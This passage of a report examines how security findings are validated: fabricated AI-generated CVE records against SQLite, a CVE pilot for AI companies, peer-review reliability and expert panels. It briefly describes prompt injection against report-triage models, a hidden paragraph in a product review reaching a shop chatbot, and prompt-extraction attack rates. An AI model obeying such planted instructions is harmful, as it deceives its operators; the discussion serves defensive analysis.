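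Searching for the cited functions and line numbers would have caught three of the six. Comparing two releases would have shown that the claimed fix didn't exist, and looking up the function's definition would have shown that the arguments were wrong. For CVE-2026-51300, both the function and the lines exist, so checking the report required reading the code.

The records nevertheless carried official-looking scores, three of them critical and three high. According to Berger, the NVD flagged the flaws as critical, and CISA, which adds its own data to CVE records, agreed. Red Hat, a Linux company, gave CVE-2026-51302 the maximum score of 10.0 and had lowered it to 7.6 by the next day. Anyone can score a flaw from its description, and everyone had the same description, so these assessments were not independent, and their agreement about how bad the flaws would be is not evidence that the flaws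 exist.

### Six tested records and 48 others

Berger also writes that a broader audit found 54 of the 55 advisories to be completely fabricated, while one described a real bug with unverified details. He shows tests for only six of the 54, and JFrog did not publish its evidence for each of the other 48. Those 48 are probably false too, because they came from the same account as the six and all six published tests gave the same result. But a study should code the six as refuted and the 48 as likely false.

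Part of JFrog's evidence is weak. JFrog ran the advisories through GPTZero, which estimates whether a text is AI-generated, and it flagged them. But AI-written reports can describe real flaws. JFrog also noted that SQLite's security page listed none of the records. Absence from that page is a useful warning sign for an old record, but a real flaw that was just reported might not be listed yet.

News coverage blurred these distinctions. The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* calls six SQLite flaws critical, although three scored below that level, and its headline treats the 54 the same as the six. The article does report Berger's useful point that a convincing fake now takes almost no effort to produce, while checking one takes as much effort as ever.

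SQLite's creator, Hipp (2026), wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, a 29 July post on the project's forum, that security analysts had begun emailing him about the records that morning. He said that there were dozens and that nobody he knew had checked them all, but that spot checks had found none that were valid. The Linux company SUSE told him that it had given many of them to Anthropic's model Claude, which concluded that they were fabricated. These checks support JFrog's wider judgement, though neither Hipp nor SUSE published a full set of results.

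Hipp later confirmed that MITRE, which had assigned the identifiers, never contacted SQLite's developers. He complained that MITRE accepted records from anybody without validation but demanded extensive validation before taking one down. By 31 July, MITRE seemed to have rejected the whole batch, according to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026). Hipp attributed the removal to pressure from people outside the project. It is unclear whether the one real bug had a published record, but if it did, rejecting everything from the account would have removed that record too.

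Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, explains that MITRE and most other CNAs rely on an honour system when they assign identifiers for other people's software, because they often lack the money to verify reports or access to the product. This is a fair defence for closed commercial software, but it is less convincing for SQLite, because its entire source code is public and searching it for a function name requires no special access and little money.

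Several organisations could have stopped the records, each with a different check.

| Stage | What happened | Check that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Submission to MITRE | MITRE's public form required no real proof of identity | Look up the cited functions and lines |
| Publication | MITRE did not contact SQLite's developers | Ask the maintainers |
| Scoring by the NVD and CISA | The records received high or critical scores | Read the cited code and trace the path |
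| Red Hat's assessment | One record briefly scored 10.0 | Run the demonstration |
| Use by companies | Automated tools could treat the records as urgent | Check SQLite's security page, then reproduce the flaw |

A search for duplicates would have found nothing, since an invented flaw has no earlier report to match.

Berger calls NIST's manual work on the NVD a safety net that broke in February 2024. NIST now enriches a smaller share of new records, but even the old process did not require analysts to reproduce a flaw. A careful analyst might have noticed that a report cited line 3555 of a 2,706-line file, but the process did not guarantee it.

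A team building a corpus should check the current status of every record before it publishes, because a record may have been rejected since the team copied it. For example, a copy of the CVE list from 30 July could contain critical SQLite flaws that MITRE rejected a day later.

### The CVE Program's forum

On 30 July, while the fake records were still in circulation, the CVE Program held its forum on AI-enabled discovery, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Participants described duplicates, false positives and reports with invented evidence, and some were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Several said that obviously bad reports were disappearing and that wrong ones now often looked professional. Readers can therefore no longer rely on clumsy writing to spot a false report, so looking up the cited code matters more.

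Duplicate reports are hard for outside researchers to avoid because they can't search a company's private list of flaws. Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom said that companies may find a flaw internally and then receive the same finding from an outside researcher months later. Long AI-generated reports can also make even legitimate findings harder to assess, according to Stig Palmquist, who spoke about open-source projects.

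Much of this work falls on maintainers, who tended to report in the forum's survey that automation had done little to reduce it. Daniel Larson of CISA said the workload also affects the CNAs of last resort, which handle flaws that no other CNA covers. These CNAs depend on suppliers to validate findings, but as reports increase, overloaded suppliers may not do so in time.

Some of this checking can be automated. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, presented MINT, a tool in development that tests whether the files and functions cited in a report exist. It also assesses the report against the project's security policy and writes a summary for a human to review. Such a tool could have flagged several of the SQLite records within minutes. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that models used to sort reports can misclassify them, fail without warning or be manipulated. An attacker could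 hide instructions to the model in the report. Galinkin also said that models tend to exaggerate severity when asked for a single score, and may do better when they assess each component of the score against set criteria.

Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued against treating the growth in CVE records as a crisis. In his view, the CVE Program exists to name flaws, and the list is growing partly because more organisations are documenting flaws that once went unrecorded. He argued that only a small fraction need urgent action, and that talk of an "apocalypse" leads managers and vendors to react badly. He would rather measure how many flaws attackers exploit and how many flaws companies fix.

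This is persuasive about published records, but the maintainers were complaining about incoming reports. A false report that a volunteer spends three hours refuting never appears in the CVE list, so Gamblin's figures could look healthy while the volunteer burns out. His colleague Ben Edwards said that AI-driven discovery doesn't translate directly into records because people still have to review and coordinate the findings.

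The survey can't show how common false reports are. Nearly half of the participants worked on receiving and validating reports, so they were likely to notice the strain. The organisers also treated the polling as a trial. A minority of participants had seen no meaningful change, and a few said the proportion of useful reports had risen.

Chris Nims of the bank Capital One questioned how much checking is worthwhile. He said engineers can spend longer deciding whether a flaw is exploitable than fixing it, and that about 80 per cent of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no changes from a person. Less checking makes sense for a company repairing real mistakes in its own code. But an unchecked, fabricated record might lead an AI agent to alter working code, and a researcher who needs to know how many flaws exist still has to check the reports.

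### The pilot for frontier AI companies

Companies that build the most capable AI models can now find flaws faster than existing CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) can process them. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the conditions under which these companies may assign CVE identifiers themselves. Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reports that on 6 August, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA described the pilot as a programme for selected AI companies to name flaws they find with their own models.

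Participants must provide reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. They must also give a weakness type, a link to the product's repository or download page, and the most usable information they can on affected versions. The fabricated SQLite records would have failed the evidence requirement. But the CVE Program does not explain what "reproducible" means when a system's output varies. A company that got another firm's chatbot to leak data in 3 of 20 attempts would have to decide for itself whether that counted as reproducible.

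Participants must check for duplicate or overlapping findings. They may not assign an identifier if the product's supplier is already a CNA. If the product's security policy names another CNA, participants must normally work with that one. Other suppliers can choose any CNA to handle the record, but if none has done so after 72 hours, the AI company may assign the identifier and publish the record.

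For a volunteer project, the 72 hours could fall over a weekend, with a report arriving at six on Friday evening and a public record appearing at six on Monday. SQLite's developers would probably be in this position, because their project isn't a CNA and Hipp found the process of becoming one too burdensome. They would at least hear about a flaw before publication, which didn't happen in July.

The 72 hours are for settling who names the flaw, not for fixing it. Participants must also follow a documented disclosure process and avoid exposing unpatched flaws unnecessarily, so they should often wait longer before publishing. Those longer periods are shrinking. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026) cut the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others.

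The most debatable instruction is that a participant should not assign an identifier if the only installations that would expose the flaw to attackers are unsupported or have no meaningful real-world security relevance. This could keep out many technically correct but useless findings, such as a crash in a program that only reads files written by its own administrator. Cerkovnik made a similar point when she said that not all vulnerabilities matter equally.

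But to follow the instruction, an AI company has to predict how other people use a product. In the ShadowRay case, if a participant had accepted that nobody should expose Ray's job interface to the internet, it might have assigned no identifier, even though attackers were exploiting the interface. The instruction is also in tension with the general CNA rules, which favour assigning an identifier when a CNA can't decide. Participants still have to follow those rules, and the CVE Board reaffirmed in August that the pilot operates within them.

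The CVE Board also asked for a small group to review scope, duplicates and credit for discoveries. In September, it planned a stricter rule that each identifier must cover only one vulnerability. It also planned escalating penalties for CNAs that break the rules, ending in possible removal from the programme.

The pilot is due to run for six months before a formal review, after which the programme may extend, change or end it. Neither the pilot document nor the Board's August minutes names a participant, and no results appear to be public as of early December 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* mentions Anthropic as a potential CNA, but that doesn't establish that Anthropic joined the pilot.

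### What human validation found at Anthropic

Anthropic's own figures, which are not from the pilot, give some idea of what human validation can achieve. By 2 November 2026, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 per cent. The firms try to reproduce each flaw, so their confirmation is much better evidence than a model's own assessment.

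Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. A real bug that fails the duplicate or relevance check therefore doesn't lower the percentage. Anthropic also prioritises severe flaws when it reports reviewed findings, so the 6,376 may not be typical of the rest.

Maintainers had received 1,862 findings after this outside review and another 3,225 without it. If the unreviewed findings were as reliable as the reviewed ones, about 190 of them would be false, but nobody has shown that they are equally reliable. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a scanner that sends unreviewed reports to open-source projects that opt in. This is reasonable if the maintainers have time to check them, and it doesn't conflict with the pilot, whose validation rule applies to CVE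 records and not to private reports.

Maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12 per cent. The rest may still be real, because fixes take time. A fix is stronger evidence of a real flaw than a reviewer's approval, because someone who knows the code has usually decided it needed changing.

### CISA's quality framework

In September 2026, CISA published a plan for improving the CVE Program. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, lists the plan's four dimensions of quality: how the programme is governed, who takes part, the data infrastructure, and the content of the records. Possible measures include the speed of governance decisions, the number and diversity of active CNAs, system uptime, the share of records that meet set criteria, and how often CNAs have to correct published records. CISA set no targets or deadlines for these.

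Experts interviewed for *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) mostly supported the plan's aims but wanted more substance. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said the programme could already measure many of these things but doesn't publish the results. Without current figures, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether quality has improved. Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP group on software identifiers, objected that the plan does nothing about the growing share of new records with no machine-readable product name.

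Better product names would make records easier to search and match, but a record with a clear product name can still be false. The fabricated CVE-2026-51302 had a product name, an exact version and a severity score, so it could have scored well for completeness. A count of corrections would have included the SQLite batch, but only after publication, and a low count could also mean that nobody was checking. It would be more direct to measure how often CNAs contact the supplier before publishing a record about someone else's software.

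## How peer review of security findings works and how reliable it is

Reproducing a flaw shows that it exists, but not whether the researcher classified it correctly, whether someone else reported it first, or whether a test on three systems supports a claim about thousands. Peer review is supposed to catch such errors, but the term covers several procedures. A referee may read a paper, a volunteer may run its code, or a committee may comment on a draft report. A finding that passes one of these reviews may not have had the check a reader assumes.

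### What each reviewer sees

| Form of review | What the reviewer sees | Question answered | Time | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference or journal referees | The paper, sometimes its code | Is the work sound, new and interesting enough to publish? | About four months at one large conference | Results that nobody can reproduce; invented data |
| Artifact evaluation | The authors' code, data and instructions | Does the code run and, for the highest badge, give the published results? | Usually some weeks, after acceptance | Poor experimental design |
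| Review of a commissioned report | A draft, perhaps with its sources | Is the report sound and clear enough to issue? | Varies, seldom published | Errors in data the reviewers never see |
| Expert panel | A list of threats with definitions | How likely or serious do experts think each threat is? | Two weeks to four months | Threats missing from the list; mistakes the experts share |
| Catalogue editors | A submission and its references | Does it belong in the catalogue, and under which entry? | Varies, seldom published | Whether the attack works; whether it is new |

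*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes refereeing at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors submitted papers by 28 May and received decisions on 28 September. Nearly every paper had at least three reviews. The review form asked about originality, quality, clarity and significance, but not whether the referee had run any code. A referee could claim to be "fairly confident" in a score without having carefully checked the mathematics or other details. Security referees similarly judge whether an attack sounds plausible and whether the experiment supports the claim, but they seldom repeat the attack.

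In artifact evaluation, volunteers try to run the authors' code. Conferences award badges for artifacts that are publicly available, that work, or that reproduce the paper's results. At most venues this happens after acceptance, and authors can decline without penalty, so a broken artifact doesn't stop publication. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that the badge for working code certifies that the code can produce results, not that it produced the numbers in the paper. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that evaluators have largely ignored whether the released code is secure.

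Review of commissioned reports is harder to assess from outside. The publication page for the RAND report by Alhajjar and colleagues states that all such reports undergo "rigorous peer review", but it doesn't name the reviewers or include their comments. Readers can't tell whether the reviewers tested the report's 31 classes of vulnerability against real cases or mainly commented on the argument.

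Editors of catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS decide whether a case is documented well enough to include and which techniques it illustrates. Novelty hardly matters, since a new case of an old technique can be very instructive. In July 2026, Bieringer and colleagues compared nine public collections of AI incidents and vulnerabilities and marked only three as containing incidents that others can reproduce. Those three did not include ATLAS's case studies, the AI Incident Database or AVID. An ATLAS entry is therefore good evidence that somebody documented an attack, but not that MITRE reproduced it.

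### Two committees judging the same papers

The best evidence on how reliable referees are comes from two experiments at NeurIPS. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. In 2021 the committees didn't know that a second copy existed. Of the 882 duplicated papers still under review when the first reviews came out that year, both committees accepted 99 and both rejected 462. They disagreed on 203, and the authors withdrew the other 118.

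The organisers report disagreement on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent. This figure counts the withdrawn papers as agreements, although the committees never decided on them. Without those papers, the rate is 203 of 764, or 27 per cent. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would produce 35 per cent disagreement among the 882. Cohen's kappa for the full set is about 0.35, which counts as only "fair" agreement.

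Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One chose 29 for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

The organisers later asked the senior reviewers about these splits and received comments on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48 per cent of the responses, the reviewer said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45 per cent, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 per cent, the reviewer thought the other committee had been right.

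In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work. The organisers rejected four papers because one committee found a fatal flaw after the other had recommended acceptance. In an ordinary year, when only one committee reviews each paper, some of these four would probably have been published. They are a small share of the 302 papers that at least one committee accepted, but the count excludes any papers with fatal flaws that both committees missed.

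Reviewers agreed much less on problems that few of them were looking for. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists, a Jaccard index of 3 ÷ 42, or 0.07. Reviewers may also disagree about subtle faults in a security experiment, because a referee who isn't looking for a fault can easily miss it.

The 2014 experiment had similar results, with split decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) used the scores from that year to estimate how much of a referee's judgement other referees share. Its model divides each score into three parts: the paper's quality as all referees see it (variance 1.28), the referee's general generosity (0.24), and the referee's personal opinion of the paper (1.27). After correcting for generosity, about half of the variation,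 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27), reflected a shared view of the paper.

The personal share may be even larger, because two committees' average scores were less correlated than the model predicts. Averaging three referees' scores should reduce the personal part to about 0.42, which gives a predicted correlation of 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 0.42), or 0.75. The observed correlation was 0.55.

Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the referees' scores had almost no relationship with citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Part of the difference could be statistical, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range makes a correlation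 harder to see. Citations also measure influence rather than correctness, and a false but alarming claim about an attack can attract many of them.

These experiments covered machine-learning papers in general, and decisions depended on how interesting a paper was as well as whether it was accurate. Reviewers would probably agree more often about whether an attack worked on a specific version of a product. Submissions rose from 1,678 to 9,122 between the two experiments without a clear increase in disagreement, so growth alone doesn't seem to have made the process less consistent.

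Both experiments took place before referees could ask a chatbot to write a review, so they don't measure how AI-written reviews affect reliability. Cortes and Lawrence warn that consistent decisions can still be wrong, for example if both committees chose papers by counting the references. If the experiments were repeated and referees on both committees used the same language model, they might agree more often only because the model made the same mistakes for both.

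### What happens when someone runs the code

*Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 744 machine-learning papers from the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. About 60 per cent of the papers came without code. The team tried to run the code that was available, spending up to an hour on each artifact that didn't work immediately, but couldn't get 56 per cent of the artifacts to run. The work took about eight person-years, which helps to explain why referees don't run the code themselves.

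A failed run doesn't prove that the published result was wrong, since the authors might have been able to fix the code in minutes. But a reader who wants to know whether the attack still works then has only the paper's description.

Olszewski and colleagues found no significant change in how often papers came with code after 2020, when the first of the four conferences introduced an artifact evaluation committee. Artifacts that went through evaluation were more likely to run than others, but this doesn't prove that evaluation improves code, because authors whose code already works have more reason to submit it for evaluation. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* cites the same study as having found no significant improvement in either availability or functionality, which is correct only for availability.

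In a larger study, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 2,009 papers published from 2013 to 2023 at four other conferences, two of which had evaluation committees. They found artifacts for 579 papers and could run about 35 per cent of those artifacts. Only 3.9 per cent of all 2,009 papers had an artifact that reproduced the results, which the team defined as coming within 10 per cent of the published figures. These rates are approximate, since the study's artifact counts for the individual conferences add up to 508, not 579.

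The two conferences with committees had very different results. At ACSAC, authors submitted about 90 per cent of artifacts for evaluation, and 40 per cent of artifacts ran. At WiSec, which introduced its committee in the same year, results were much like those at the two conferences without one. Having a committee appears to help only if most authors use it. Even then, the code may not stay available. The researchers found 56 broken links to code, more than half of them in papers from the previous four years.

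The highest badge doesn't guarantee that other people can use an artifact either. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* examined 97 artifacts whose main results independent evaluators had reproduced. According to *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (2026), ISI's account of the study, there was still significant room for improvement. An attack that runs only on its author's test system is hard to try on a newer model.

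*From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) is probably the most relevant audit for AI security. It covers 104 papers that use language models or AI agents to validate vulnerabilities, 59 of which had a publicly available artifact. Chen tried 18 artifacts. Ten completed their stated workflow as supplied, and one more worked after repairs to its software environment. With only 18 tested, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

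Chen's method is more useful than the percentage because it separates code that runs from code that demonstrates a flaw. An exploit may appear to succeed because it crashes a program, even though the crash is unrelated to the reported vulnerability. Chen also ran some exploits against the repaired version. If the program still crashes after the repair, the crash doesn't show that the exploit used that flaw. Artifact evaluators could add this test without judging the whole paper, if a repaired version exists.

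### Faults in papers that passed review

A repeatable experiment can still be badly designed. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examines nine design faults, which it calls pitfalls, in research on language models and security. It covers all 72 relevant papers published in 2023 and 2024 at eight leading security and software engineering conferences. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and only 15.7 per cent of the instances found were discussed in the papers themselves.

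The most common pitfall was failing to identify the model precisely. It affected 53 papers throughout and another nine in part, and none of them discussed it. Evertz and colleagues tested its effect with a game in which attackers try to extract a secret from a model's instructions. They made 1,000 attempts on each model version, using 16 kinds of attack. The attempts succeeded 4.6 per cent of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1 per cent against another. A paper that names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could therefore overstate or understate the risk more than threefold.

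The differences can be even larger for models that people download. Developers often compress these models by storing their numbers less precisely, a process called quantization. A copy of CodeLlama compressed to 2 bits per number output the secret in 69.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 15.5 per cent for a copy compressed to 4 bits. Reporting the 2-bit result as the figure for "CodeLlama" would badly mislead people who use the 4-bit copy.

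Another pitfall, generalising from the models tested to others, affected 34 of the papers. Data leakage, in which a model may already have seen the test questions in training, affected up to 47. The reviewers labelled 27 of those 47 as only "likely" affected, because companies rarely publish their training data. In a controlled test, leaking a fifth of the test data into training raised a vulnerability detector's F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11, which is enough to reverse the order of two closely matched detectors.

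Although every paper in the study has a pitfall, some of their conclusions may still be right, and some pitfalls are unavoidable when a company keeps its model secret. Referees may also have noticed a pitfall and accepted it as a reasonable compromise. That is less plausible for the missing model versions, since a referee could easily have asked for a version name and adding it takes one line. The study is better evidence that referees tolerate poor reporting than that they approve false results.

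These faults also occur outside research on language models. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an older study of 30 papers on machine learning in security, of which 90 per cent had unrepresentative samples and 60 per cent had an unsuitable threat model. A team can't assume that the conference has dealt with such problems, but it can check a paper's model version, test data and range of models itself, usually within an hour, before adding the finding to a corpus.

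### How the Delphi method works

Referees judge a finished piece of work. For a question such as which AI threats will matter most in three years, there may be no experiment to referee. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for such questions. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the usual steps:

1. The organisers send each expert the same background material and questions.
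2. Each expert gives an estimate and written reasons without seeing anyone else's answers.
3. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, including the reasons for unusually high and low estimates.
4. The experts revise their answers or keep them.
5. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much or the planned number of rounds is over.

Anonymity keeps a famous researcher or a senior manager from deciding the answer for everyone else. It also lets experts change their minds without embarrassment. But the process is slow, since three rounds typically take three to four months.

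Suppose 20 experts rate the threat of poisoned agent memory from 1 to 5, and their scores are spread almost evenly from 2 to 5. Their comments show that some had laboratory attacks in mind and others only products in use. The organisers restrict the question to products in use and ask again. One expert now gives a 2, five give a 3, thirteen give a 4 and one gives a 5. The median is now 4, with 65 per cent of the scores at the median and 95 per cent within one point of it.

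The invented panel's answers would meet the strict rule in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which requires more than 60 per cent of answers to be at the median and at least 90 per cent to be within one point of it. The panel agreed mainly because the question became clearer, and no one learned anything new about the threat. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) states that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". It advises researchers to report how they chose the experts, how many dropped out, when they had planned to stop and how they measured agreement.

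Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with language models playing different specialists. The models' estimates matched those of human panels on most questions. In a study of ransomware, the models' estimates differed systematically from the humans' until the researchers found that the question was ambiguous and reworded it. This suggests that such panels could be a cheap way to find badly worded questions before asking people. They are riskier as a substitute for people, because five specialists played by one model lack the independent experience of five human experts.

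### Two panels that ranked AI threats

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts in 37 countries to judge 24 risks from AI over three rounds, from September to November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The risks included security vulnerabilities in AI systems and the use of AI in cyberattacks. Experts rated only the subjects they knew, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk.

On average, the experts gave a 21 per cent chance that, without new safeguards, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The 95 per cent interval, 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, describes uncertainty about the average opinion. The real chance could lie well outside it if the experts share a mistaken belief.

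The experts' estimates may well be too pessimistic. Some experts nominated themselves, and people who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer. Saeri and colleagues also point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The study is useful for comparing broad concerns, but it can't validate a particular threat vector because a single category covers everything from state weapons programmes to one person misusing a chatbot.

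*Foresight Cybersecurity Threats for 2030* (Mattioli and Malatras, 2024) describes a smaller panel whose task was closer to maintaining a threat list. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, asked experts to reassess threats it had identified in 2022. It used a "real-time" Delphi, in which participants could return to a website and revise their answers over about two weeks. Of the 33 experts invited, 24 took part and 13 were highly active.

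The experts scored 21 threats for impact and likelihood, and the agency multiplied each threat's two average scores. "Abuse of AI" came ninth with 13.22. Two older threats fell out of the top ten. One of them, a lack of control over space infrastructure, scored 12.52, close to the tenth-place threat's 12.99. There were so few experts that a few changed votes could reverse that order.

The comparison with 2022 is also weaker than it looks, because the earlier scores were whole numbers and the new ones were averages. A threat that had scored 5 could not rise, and it would fall if even one expert gave it a 4. This probably explains part of the apparent decline in attacks through software suppliers, whose score fell from 5 to 4.21 on both measures.

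The report's table of changes also mistakenly repeats the changes in likelihood in the column for impact. The impact score for "Abuse of AI" fell from 4 to 3.43, but the table shows a rise of 0.86. The text also describes a rise in impact for dependence on cross-border service providers, although the score fell from 5 to 4.14. ENISA had consulted a working group, a network of national officials and an advisory group, and described the findings as "verified and crosschecked". A reviewer who checked the subtraction in any row would probably have noticed the error. Large groups of reviewers may be especially prone to missing such errors, since each person can assume that someone else has checked the arithmetic.

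### Biases and what can be done about them

Recent news can lead experts to rate a threat higher. ENISA's panel met in autumn 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and raised the likelihood of both AI threats. The agency called this unsurprising given the wide coverage of new AI applications. The increase might have been correct, but coverage is a poor reason for it. Organisers can ask experts to name the events behind a score, then check whether the events from more than three months ago still justify it.

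Earlier results can also influence a review. ENISA's panel began with threats chosen in an earlier exercise, and one participant warned that this limits people's ability to notice threats outside the current frame. Participants suggested four new threats, including excessive trust in algorithms, but these weren't among the 21 that the panel scored. It would be better to ask for new threats first, add them to the old ones in random order, and score everything together. Saeri and colleagues filled in experts' earlier answers in later rounds to save them work, but this may have discouraged them from reconsidering.

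Reviewers who share an employer or work in the same small field can make the same mistake. Elie Alhajjar, who led RAND's study of AI vulnerabilities, and Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, both co-authored the 272-expert study, and many of its co-authors also sat on its panel. This isn't improper, but it makes agreement between these projects weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected ones. Two experts who gave Bieringer and colleagues detailed feedback on their incident form later became its co-authors, so they don't count as independent reviewers of the form, though their advice may have improved it.

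The most useful remedy is to have reviewers record a first judgement before they see anyone else's. Evertz and colleagues had two people assess each paper separately, discuss their differences and take unresolved cases to a larger group. The team recorded both the initial and final decisions. Outsiders know how many labels changed in the OWASP ranking only because its reviewer kept the original labels.

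Declaring interests is harder when a panel is anonymous. In the 272-expert study, the five core researchers declared no competing interests, but some panellists may have worked for organisations with a stake in the results. The study also discloses that an Australian bank funded it and reviewed its design, which matters because the panel rated finance among the most vulnerable sectors. Organisers can publish average scores for each type of employer, which informs readers while protecting individual panellists. If people who work for AI developers rate a threat at 2 and everyone else rates it at 4, the overall average hides that difference.

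The published report should also include dissent. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used a variant of the Delphi method called a Policy Delphi with 29 European experts, and designed the first round to find the questions on which they disagreed most. The report should also record what kind of disagreement remains. Saeri and colleagues distinguish disputes about who is exposed to a risk, which better evidence could settle, from disputes about who should be responsible for it, which depend largely on values. If a threat list records that "four of twenty reviewers thought this attack works only on withdrawn models", the next team knows what to test.

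### Before publication or after

Review before publication is useful because mistakes are easiest to correct before anyone has copied them. The fabricated SQLite records, for example, had already reached security teams when MITRE rejected them. A referee who asks for a model's version also has some power over an author who wants the paper accepted, whereas the author can ignore the same request after publication.

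Supporters of fast publication reply that this protection is slow and unreliable. All 72 papers in the pitfalls study had already passed review, and the NeurIPS committees often reached opposite decisions about the same work. During a four-month review, a vendor may also change the chatbot that the attack targets. If attackers are already using the technique, the delay mainly affects defenders. Publishing early lets anyone with the right system test the claim, not just three referees.

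But many findings never attract those extra readers. A hundred people may try a dramatic jailbreak the day it is published, while nobody may check a flaw in an obscure document-search library. Corrections also tend to get less attention than the original claims. Publishing the details of a real flaw before it is fixed can help attackers, so the need for speed is a better reason to tell the vendor at once than to tell everyone.

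Much of this conflict comes from asking reviewers to judge both whether a finding is correct and whether it is important. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an alternative, used by the journal PLOS One, in which reviewers assess only technical correctness and readers judge importance. This seems well suited to security findings, because the NeurIPS results suggest that much disagreement is about the value of a contribution, and others can check the result of a test on a named version of a system.

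A catalogue's editors could publish entries quickly and state how far each has been checked. In the kettle case, the finder would tell the shop privately on the first day. Once the shop had blocked outside images, the editors could publish an entry marked "tested by the finder only", with the model's version and the number of successful attempts. If an outsider later reproduced the leak in 6 of 20 attempts, the editors would add that result and its date. Researchers could use the first version as a warning, but should wait for the second before counting the entry as a confirmed vulnerability.

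## Reviewing whether old findings are still relevant

A catalogue entry can be correct when published but misleading a year later because the systems it describes have changed. A security team that relies on outdated entries wastes time on attacks that no longer work. Removing entries too early is also risky, because attackers keep using old flaws, and an attack that seems obsolete may work again after minor changes.

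### How findings lose relevance

A finding is most clearly out of date when the system it describes no longer exists. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, so users can no longer exploit the flaw that let them corrupt it, although other chatbots that learn from their users could still have the same weakness. Findings about a downloadable model can remain relevant even after the developer deletes the files from its site, because copies keep running on other people's machines.

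A patch also protects only those who install it. Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, had a flaw that let outsiders run their own code on a server. According to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), a page that tracks the flaw, version 1.3.0 fixed it, and on 5 May 2025 CISA listed it as exploited. Posts collected on the page report that an attacker used it against a decoy server in November 2026, a year and a half later. This shows that attackers still try the flaw, but not that anyone still running the old version lost data, because a decoy records attempts and automated tools can try old flaws with little effort.

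Sometimes a system is still in use but no longer meets the conditions an attack needs. The attack on Gmail's spam filter, for example, needed a filter that kept learning from new mail. If the online shop stops giving product reviews to its chatbot, the hidden paragraph in the kettle review can't reach the model. Such changes are easy to undo, and a redesign could bring the reviews back, so an entry should name the conditions its attack depends on.

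Finally, a better description can replace an old one. The attack that Iyer and colleagues found under 29 names needs only one entry. They also found that sixty entries in their own taxonomy each covered ten or more distinct techniques, and that one, for altered images, covered 126. An entry that broad needs splitting before anyone can review it, because some of its techniques may have stopped working while others still work.

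### Four questions and four decisions

Asking reviewers whether a finding is "still relevant" invites them to weigh several facts at once, and they may weigh them differently. It is better to ask about each fact separately.

| Question | Where to look | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Is the affected system still in use? | Vendors' withdrawal notices, download figures, internet scans | Assuming that everyone has upgraded |
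| Does the attack work on current versions? | A retest, first as published and then adapted | Treating a few failures as proof |
| Has anyone exploited it? | KEV, threat reports, incident databases, the operator's logs | Treating the lack of a record as the lack of an attack |
| Do present defences change the outcome? | The same test with the usual defences on and off | Crediting the model with what a filter did |

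Each reviewer should first answer alone, and "unknown" has to be an acceptable answer, or people will guess.

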